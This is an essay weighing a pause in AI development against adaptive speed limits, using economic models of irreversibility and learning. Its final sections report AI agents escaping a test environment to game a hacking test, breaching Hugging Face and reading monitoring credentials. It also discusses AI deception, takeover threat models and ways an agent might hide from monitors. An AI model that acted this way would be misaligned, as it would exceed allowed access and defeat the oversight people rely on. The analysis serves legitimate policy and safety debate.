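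A pause in AI development also causes losses that cannot be recovered, although they are less visible than unused equipment. Patients die waiting, and research teams may break up. Kolstad's result means that governments should not necessarily be more cautious just because AI might do irreversible harm and researchers are likely to learn more about it.

One response is to make precautions temporary. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* used an empirical model of the climate and the economy to study whether to postpone controlling emissions until people know more. Its results suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. By analogy, a pause that ends unless governments renew it might be better than a ban that lasts until they repeal it, though much would depend on whether developers just waited for the pause to end.

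Even without sunk equipment, the older view does not hold in general. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had relied on special cases, and he worked out sufficient conditions for the prospect of learning to justify more caution, or less. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither set of conditions, so Epstein's analysis can't determine which effect learning has in that model. They then derived their own sufficient condition. For the working-paper version, they also adapted an existing empirical model of warming to include uncertainty, learning and irreversibility. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected better information should cut emissions less now than one that expected none.

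The prospect of learning more about climate change gives a government one reason to act early and another to wait. If it will know in ten years how bad the damage is, it has more reason to keep its options open by cutting emissions now. It also has less need to make sacrifices before it knows whether they are necessary, because it can make large cuts later if the news is bad and avoid them if the news is good. Keeping options open matters most when later cuts might come too late. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), a Norwegian working paper, the irreversibility of climate change adds value to early action as long as there is some chance that people will want to undo past emissions and be unable to. Supporters of a pause believe there is such a chance with AI. If they are wrong and a later correction would always work, this reason for early caution disappears.

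Pindyck treats the decision as one of timing. In his main model, a government can pay a sunk cost at any moment to eliminate emissions of a pollutant for good. The harm from each ton changes at random, so people know the present harm but not the future harm. In his numerical example, the government can eliminate emissions of 300,000 tons a year for $2 billion, and each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. The interest rate is 4 percent, 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, and the harm per ton has a volatility of 20 percent a year.

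In an ordinary calculation with no uncertainty, acting would be worthwhile once the harm reached $16 a ton. At $20, acting at once would bring a net gain of about $0.5 billion. But Pindyck puts the value of keeping the option to act later at $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32, or nearly $60 if the volatility doubles. In his models, more uncertainty always means more delay in cutting emissions.

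He also found that permanent damage weakens the case for delay. In another version of the model, the uncertainty is about how much pollutant will accumulate. With one set of values, the government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons if 2 percent of it disappears each year, but at about 6.7 million tons if none does.

According to Pindyck, uncertainty favours delay because adopting the policy commits the government to lower emissions for the whole of the future, while doing nothing for another month adds only one month's emissions. With AI, the same reasoning can favour caution, because launching a system that might take control commits everybody at once, while a pause that governments renew every year commits them to only one more year of losses. But a treaty that governments have deliberately made hard to leave is closer to Pindyck's policy, so uncertainty about how dangerous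 AI is becomes a reason to delay signing it.

Pindyck concedes that it may be extreme to assume that all of a policy's costs are sunk. Changing other assumptions can also change the advice. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, likewise study a pollutant that accumulates and can be controlled only through irreversible investment. They find no simple rule when uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposite effects. When uncertainty is large enough, they find that the government should curb emissions at once. Great uncertainty about a technology is therefore not a general argument for either side.

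### When does the prospect of learning justify more caution?

The prospect of learning may also fail to support caution for reasons other than sunk costs. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two economies that face the same risk from a substance that may be toxic. In one, scientists will later discover more about how toxic it is. People consume the substance in two periods, and the damage comes in the second, in proportion to how much has built up. The question is whether people who expect the discovery should consume less in the first period.

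Even when nothing is irreversible, better information has two opposite effects on how much people consume today. People can consume more on average in the second period because they will know when consumption is safe. They expect to be better off, so they have less reason to cut back now, which Gollier and colleagues call the wealth effect. But their future consumption also becomes less predictable, because it will depend on what the scientists find. People who save more when their future income is less certain will consume less today, which is the precautionary effect.

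Which effect is stronger depends on *v*, the function that relates people's satisfaction to their consumption. Economists measure dislike of risk by absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and the tendency to save against future risk by absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Better prospects of learning justify more caution now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, *P* ≥ 2*A*.

The functions economists use most often have constant relative risk aversion, γ. If consumption is *c*, then *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*. Prudence is at least twice risk aversion when γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, which means γ is at most 1. At exactly 1, the expected discovery makes no difference to today's consumption. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares would take a value of about 30. The condition is therefore demanding and may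 not hold. For some other functions *v*, *P* ≥ 2*A* is enough only if the risk is small or has only two possible sizes.

Gollier and colleagues also model irreversibility, by assuming that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. They find that irreversibility always favours caution, and that it reinforces the precautionary effect if *P* ≥ 2*A*. In their numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information lowers today's consumption from 10 to 4 when people can remove the substance and to less than 2 when they cannot. With γ = 2, the two effects oppose each other. Better information raises consumption if the damage is reversible, and may raise or lower it if the damage is irreversible.

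*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution. It argues that irreversibility justifies keeping options open in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between the present and the future. In the standard formula that willingness is 1/γ, so a high γ is a problem here too.

Attitudes to risk made no difference in the two-period example because the government's choice there was all or nothing, and waiting left it with a full choice later. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, each bit of consumption today also adds directly to tomorrow's exposure. Some harms from AI might build up this way, such as dependence on systems nobody fully understands. A single launch that could end human control is more like felling the redwoods, so γ matters much less there than whether the government will learn anything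 by waiting. Gollier and colleagues assume that scientists will make their discovery however much of the substance people consume. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, *L* in the example is zero and waiting is worth 31.

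## Does waiting teach us what we need to know?

Keeping a choice open is useful only if people know more by the time they choose. Whether they would learn more during a pause in AI development depends on how they find out what AI does.

Some information arrives as time passes, even if nobody builds or uses anything new. Gaining it is called learning by waiting. Researchers might spend two years studying an existing model and discover how to tell when it is lying. Other information arrives only when people build or use the technology, which is learning by doing. If a larger model can deceive its testers and no smaller one can, nobody will observe this until somebody trains the larger model. A pause on training larger models leaves plenty of time for learning by waiting, and people also keep learning from the systems they already use, but they learn nothing directly about larger models that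 haven't been trained.

### Harms that become known with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, such as schools or banks. Each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

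The disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives at a constant rate λ whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Each quiet year therefore makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If they start with a probability μ₀ of disaster, then after *t* quiet years the probability is

μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀).

In their numerical example, μ₀ is 20 percent and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. The probability falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and 8 percent after twenty.

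A sector should switch once its extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back, so the sectors with the least to lose should switch first. The example assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors that switch cannot go back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

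The better technology is adopted more slowly for two reasons. Faster growth makes a late disaster worse, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. It also moves most of the benefit into the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. Adoption of the better technology still starts earlier, but it finishes later. Under the paper's rule, the first sector should switch after about nine years in the faster case and about eighteen in the slower one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

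Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider a regulatory sandbox, which would let sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date.

These results support slow adoption much more than they support a pause in development. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits twenty years gets a far better version. A halt to training would stop much of that improvement. The household in the model also lives forever, so the model leaves out people who would die before they could use the technology.

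The most important assumption is that learning doesn't depend on use. Acemoglu and Lensman make it for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

### Harms that appear only in use

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that a government learns whether AI is harmful by adopting it. In the model, the government chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. The government therefore learns nothing unless it adopts some AI, and it needs full adoption to be certain of learning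 the truth.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning". It works fairly well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in tests as in later use, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over a longer period it might also give them personal tuition. A laboratory would probably detect only the first effect. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as other harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

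Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Let μ be the probability of harm and δ the weight the government gives to the second period. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth *b* − μ*d* in the first period. In the second it is worth δ(1 − μ)*b*, because the government continues only if AI has proved harmless. The total is positive if

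μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, this limit is about 39 percent. A government that could learn nothing would adopt only if μ were below 25 percent. If μ is between 25 and about 39 percent, a government that can learn from adopting should accept an expected loss at first in order to learn.

If adoption is irreversible, the government cannot later use less AI than it did in the first period. The table gives the best first-period adoption level for the same values of *b*, *d* and δ.

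| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | About 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | About 45% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

These figures come from the payoffs in the model. Two formulas in Gans's 2024 draft contain algebra errors, so they give different numbers, but the general pattern is the same. When nobody can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic government more careful and may lead a mildly pessimistic one to adopt some AI. A more pessimistic government adopts none.

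The advice changes if a government can learn in the lab. If adoption is reversible, the government has no reason to adopt early in order to learn, so it adopts now if the odds already look good and otherwise waits for the lab results. If adoption is irreversible, it has a reason to hold back even when the odds look good.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which resemble those of earlier information technology. It may be roughly right to assume that a government can see these harms and then scale AI back. An AI takeover would not be reversible in this way, because the first clear sign of trouble might come when nobody could respond. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for general readers, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be difficult to reverse. He recommends running more small-scale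 experiments rather than pausing, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage.

### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A developer's choices trace a path on a chart with time along the bottom and the level of the technology up the side. The level might be the size of the largest AI model or the number of people using the technology. Moving up brings learning by doing and moving right brings learning by waiting, so people know at least as much at a later, higher point as at an earlier, lower one.

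Nobody can say in general whether people would know more after reaching a high level of AI capability early or a lower level later. Even the combined knowledge from both might be less than what they would learn by reaching the high level and staying there, because some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for years. New evidence can also change how people should interpret earlier evidence. An oddity in a small model may seem harmless until the same oddity causes damage in a large one.

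Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that society can scale the technology up or hold it steady, but can never scale it back. This is the assumption most favourable to caution. The higher the level, the more society gains if the technology is good and loses if it is bad. Scaling up too fast may leave people stuck at a harmful level, while scaling up too slowly postpones the gains.

A firm chooses the path, and it is more eager to scale up than society would like because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The firm may also know things the regulator doesn't, and the regulator is unsure how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all these possibilities.

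They prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a policy. At each date, the regulator uses what it knows to work out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the firm to go further. Up to that cap, the firm pays no tax and decides for itself. The regulator can raise the cap when the news is good and leave it in place when the news is bad.

No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator cannot improve on the path it would choose itself. The proof also shows that the speed limit never does worse than that path, even if the firm stops below the cap. Suppose the next step would bring society a benefit of 10 if the technology is good and a harm of 10 if it is bad, and the firm counts the whole benefit but only half the harm. Society wants the step if the chance that the technology is bad is below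 one half, while the firm wants it if that chance is below two thirds. If the firm declines the step, the chance must be at least two thirds, so society would decline it too.

A firm may also hold back because it expects to learn more later and wants to be able to act on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society also gains from this restraint, because a firm that gives less weight to harm than society does has less reason to wait for a warning.

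A tax on every step would weaken this link between what the firm knows and what it does, because the firm might stop to save money even if it had learned nothing bad. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, recommends a fixed entry fee and a hard quota for a similar reason. Once the firm has paid the fee, it can continue its research up to the quota without paying more tax, so its decision to stop depends as much as possible on its own findings.

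### Why the regulator would keep to it

The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot replace the rest of the policy with one that does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, no other policy has both this property and the worst-case guarantee.

Any other policy with the same guarantee must impose the same caps and not, on balance, penalise the firm for going up to them. It can differ only in what the firm pays or receives along the way. Suppose the regulator takes a deposit at the start and refunds it when the firm reaches the cap. A firm that discovers a danger halfway may carry on just to get its money back. Once the regulator has the deposit, it would do better to abandon the original policy and change the terms so that stopping early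 costs the firm nothing. A plain cap involves no payments, so the regulator has no payment terms to change.

An adaptive limit avoids the problem with an AI treaty that governments have made hard to leave. It does not need to bind them, because at each date it is the limit they would choose on the evidence they have. However, the regulator in the model always serves the public and can enforce any limit, so the theorem does not cover a government that gives in to lobbying. The model also has only one firm, so no rival can take advantage of the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

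Their result is also compatible with a pause. If the regulator thinks the next step is not worth taking on present evidence, the cap stays where it is. The result counts only against a pause that continues regardless of what people learn.

Waiting can give people time to make a technology safer as well as to find out whether it is safe. In an extension of the model, a bad technology may become good as safety research and new laws catch up with it. This happens no faster at higher levels of technology, and perhaps more slowly. The best policy in this version is still an adaptive speed limit, but the right limit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

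Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes this second argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance.

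*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that cites Reuters.

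A fixed wait is easier to check than an adaptive limit, but unless the rules allow an extension, it ends on schedule even if tests have found something worrying. Two weeks is also too short to reveal harms that appear only after months of use.

### Was the 2023 call for a pause premature?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to agree on shared safety rules intended to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. More than 27,000 people, including Acemoglu, had signed the letter by early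 May.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think this call "seems premature" in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that people have learned a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers from continued scaling.

The absence of significant harm may be weaker evidence than it looks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster reduce its probability only from 20 percent to about 17.7 percent, because a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. If the average were two years, the same three years would reduce the probability to about 5 percent. Signatories who feared the models that came just after GPT-4 should therefore have changed their minds considerably. Those who feared only much more capable systems have had little reason to, since they too expected no significant harm in the first few years.

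A justified precaution will also often turn out to have been unnecessary. In the earlier two-period example, waiting is clearly the better choice if it reveals the truth, but nine out of ten governments that wait will discover that they didn't need to. They were still right to wait, just as a homeowner can be right to buy fire insurance for a house that never burns down.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model, the regulator sets each cap using only what it knows at the time, so the right cap for 2023 depends on the evidence available in 2023. Events up to 2026 can show that the pause would have been unnecessary, but not that it would have been a bad bet. To show that, a critic would have to argue that the danger already looked too small in 2023 to justify a pause, or that we would have learned too little in six months to make the delay worthwhile.

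Their point about learning is stronger, because it concerns the downside of a pause. Developers and users learned things from the more powerful models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, but a six-month pause would have delayed most of those lessons by only about six months. The downside would have been much larger if governments had kept the pause in place until developers could prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt, since some of the evidence they needed might have come only from the forbidden models.

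The letter also makes two proposals that are closer to an adaptive speed limit than to a halt. First, it quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, and says that point has come. Second, it calls for greater confidence in systems with larger potential effects.

### Small steps and steps that nobody can undo

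The asymmetry claim supports slow, stepwise scaling more strongly than a full stop, because people can learn from small steps while risking less. In the two-period example, suppose the government can learn about the technology only by using it, and spends the first period on a trial at one tenth of full scale. If the technology is safe, the trial recovers a tenth of the benefit that waiting would have lost. If it is dangerous, the trial causes a loss of 50, a tenth of the full-scale loss, and reveals the danger. The trial is then worth 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50 = 76.9. Going ahead at full scale is worth 40, and waiting, which teaches nothing here, is worth 31.

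This assumes that a small trial does small damage. If any use of the technology could cause the whole loss of 500, the trial is worth only 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 500 = 31.9, which is less than going ahead at full scale, because the government would run the same risk and receive most of the benefits later. Irreversible mistakes are therefore tolerable in a stepwise policy if they are small, but not if a single step can cause the whole loss.

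A small step must also reveal something about the larger ones. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, an investor's model of how firms adopt AI, finds that a pilot project is better than waiting only if what the firm learns from it is worth more than it costs. Tewari argues that advice to start small is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to the full system. With AI they may not, because a model too weak to escape human control cannot show how a stronger one would behave if it could escape. A limit on computing power also keeps the steps small only if danger grows gradually with that power. If a modest increase produced a sudden jump in ability, developers could obey the limit and still take a very large step.

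So the case for stepwise scaling fails for any step that might end people's ability to correct mistakes, however small that step looks beforehand. People can learn about such a step only by studying the systems they already have. This is part of Bostrom's reason for pausing late, when those systems are more like the dangerous system.

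## Would a mistake of haste with AI be uncorrectable?

Haste with AI could go wrong in many ways, and most would leave people able to respond. For example, a developer might publish a model it should have kept private, or a country might come to rely on AI systems it cannot trust. Premise 3 of the asymmetry argument is only that haste *can* destroy the capacity to correct, so a single kind of error that does so would make it true. But the argument is much weaker if that kind of error is very unlikely.

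People can correct an error only if someone notices it in time and is able and willing to act. The table applies these conditions to five errors.

| Error of haste | Would people notice in time? | Would anybody be able to act? | Would they be willing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | Usually, once criminals start using it | Not against the copies, but possible victims can protect themselves | Yes, if they can afford it |
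| Deep economic dependence | Yes, because it grows over years | Yes, at a rising cost | Doubtful |
| Spreading knowledge of weapons | Perhaps only after an attack | Yes, by controlling materials and equipment | Yes |
| A few people seizing power | Perhaps, unless they prepare in secret | Mainly those who seized it | No |
| Loss of human control over AI | Perhaps not, if the AI conceals it | Perhaps nobody | Yes, but it may not help |

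### Published models, dependence and weapons knowledge

A developer cannot recall published weights, so any correction has to happen outside the model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse belong there anyway. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people from fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

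In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point to programs that search software for security flaws. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became important tools for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They accept that attackers can use a new model immediately, without the slow reorganisation that companies need, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Publishing a model too hastily could therefore do a lot of damage before defenders caught up, but they could still catch up. The exception is a model that could escape human control, because its developer could not switch off the copies.

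People can see economic dependence on AI growing, but it is hard to find anyone willing to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this dependence to build up slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Electricity did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after the first central power station. Financial dependence on AI has grown faster. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to AI, and a third of American wealth depends on the same shares.

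If a government stopped AI development, share prices would fall and hurt many people's savings, which makes correction expensive and unpopular. But the government would still have the power to make laws. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about concentration. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single fault could destroy data on all of them at once.

Governments can't recall knowledge of how to make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's role in bioterrorism to that of the internet, which already makes information about bioweapons widely available. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. The comparison probably understates what AI adds, since an attacker can't ask a web page why an experiment failed. Even so, governments can still tighten control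 over materials and equipment after a hasty release. Unless an attack came close to killing everyone, the survivors could still prevent the next one.

### Seizure of power and loss of control

If a small group used AI to seize power, the people best able to reverse the mistake would be the ones who had gained from it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did this work instead, opponents would lose one of the main ways of removing a government. Narayanan and Kapoor list the concentration of power among the serious risks of AI, but they doubt that such risks are existential. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although it might matter most in a seizure of power. Too much caution could lead to the same outcome, because restricting AI to a few approved companies also concentrates power.

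Loss of human control could prevent correction at every stage. An AI system with goals of its own might hide them from its testers, act faster than they could respond, and disable whoever tried to stop it. A dictatorship leaves some humans able to change course, but loss of control to AI might leave nobody able to, even if everyone wanted to.

### The argument that there is only one chance

Bostrom gave the general form of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). People usually manage danger by trial and error, seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. He argued that this cannot work for existential catastrophes because nobody would have a chance to learn from the first one. Toby Ord, another philosopher, developed the point in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity's institutions grew out of experience with smaller disasters, but it has to prevent existential catastrophes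 without ever having experienced one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their starting point is that AI systems are "grown not crafted", a phrase used in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Soares. Developers train a system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the result what its goals are.

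*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a critic of the book, argues that a superintelligence would have reason to eliminate people who might interfere, because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and nobody can switch it off.

Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak to take over, and these tests cannot show how a stronger system would behave. The methods for controlling a system that is strong enough to take over have to work the first time, because if they fail, nobody will have a chance to improve them.

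*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares superintelligence with space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. It describes the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to fail seriously. Controllers could still update its software from Earth, and in November 1982 they sent instructions meant to help the battery. The instructions accidentally overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander, and with it the only means of correcting the mistake.

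Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. In a passage quoted in a comment on the same essay, Christiano expects researchers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". This is a good reason to doubt that the first superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But it doesn't refute premise 3, because practice makes a fatal mistake less likely without making it easier to repair.

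A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The difficulty of alignment affects only how likely the mistake is. But if an attempted takeover failed, people could still respond, and frightening failures in weaker systems might persuade them to stop before anyone built a stronger one.

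### The case for repair after failure

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI, as they have with electricity and the internet. Their main reason is that benefits and harms come mostly from using AI, not developing it. Before a better model can transform society, companies must build products from it, and people and organisations must change how they work. With earlier technologies this took decades, and each stage gives people a chance to step in.

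One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In testing, it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would come too late for a useful prediction. They cite such failures to explain why hospitals and other high-risk users adopt complex AI slowly. The failure was serious, but doctors were still making the decisions and could see that the tool was unreliable.

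They expect organisations to catch an overly literal AI system in the same way. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it could control anything important.

A deceptive system might pass such tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and restrict what the system can access. They can also install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Regulators introduced similar devices in share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

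They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose relying on rules that keep powerful models in a few hands, because one leak could defeat such rules. A society with several layers of defence can survive the failure of one layer. They admit that some measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. If AI develops differently than they expect, they want policymakers to be ready to change their approach.

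### Can AI gain power without permission?

Both sides expect AI to become much more capable, but they disagree about whether a capable system could gain power without people's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people can keep a system from gaining dangerous power by controlling the money, equipment and authority they give it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a sufficiently capable system could get these for itself, for instance by hacking computers or deceiving the people who run them.

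The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, identifies recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement. It expects AI to begin this process within two to ten years and to become so capable that present estimates of its limits will be irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits are outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a system may need to run slow experiments on people to find out whether a drug works. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs.

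That condition seems closer now than when they first wrote. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of its code. The company also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

The speed of improvement also affects how much people can learn before the critical try. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces roughly the first two thirds of the book to arguments made online between 2005 and 2008. In those arguments, an AI improves itself so quickly that its values end up unrecognisable. Tests on the original system would then reveal little about the final one. If progress is slower, researchers could run Christiano's experiments on systems much more like the dangerous one.

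AI's slow effects so far do not settle whether a mistake of haste could be corrected. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies.

### Two corrections in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented.

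To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the method find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and it disagreed that this justified withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people. S&P Global (2026) reports that the department did not have other agencies review the order, and that an official told Congress in July that it had not needed to.

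*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June and that Anthropic had its models back online by 1 July. The government had withdrawn a widely used model almost at once and let it return less than three weeks later. It could not have withdrawn the model if Anthropic had published the weights. If the company was right about the flaws, the withdrawal was a small error of excessive caution.

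A more serious mistake came to light at OpenAI that summer. In July, to score better on a hacking test, AI agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

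OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to prevent this. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion into Hugging Face when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour, because it sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by exploiting security flaws.

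OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

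The large training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also built a test based on the breach, to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials without its usual safeguards, while Astra, a newer model, never did.

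The breach counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm comes from using AI and not from developing it. The model mainly responsible harmed another company even though OpenAI had not released it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that OpenAI responded as they recommend, by isolating and monitoring its systems better.

### Would such corrections work on stronger systems?

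These episodes show that people can still stop current AI systems, withdraw them and change how they behave, even after missing several warnings. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because both sides would have expected them. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people can correct their mistakes until some system becomes powerful enough to stop them.

Correction was easier because the agents were trying to complete a test, not avoid a shutdown. An agent trying to stay hidden might have used the monitoring credentials to conceal its actions. Astra's result is encouraging, but a more capable system might behave well only because it recognised such a test. Correction was also easier because the machines belonged to companies that could turn them off. Turning off a developer's machines would not stop a system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

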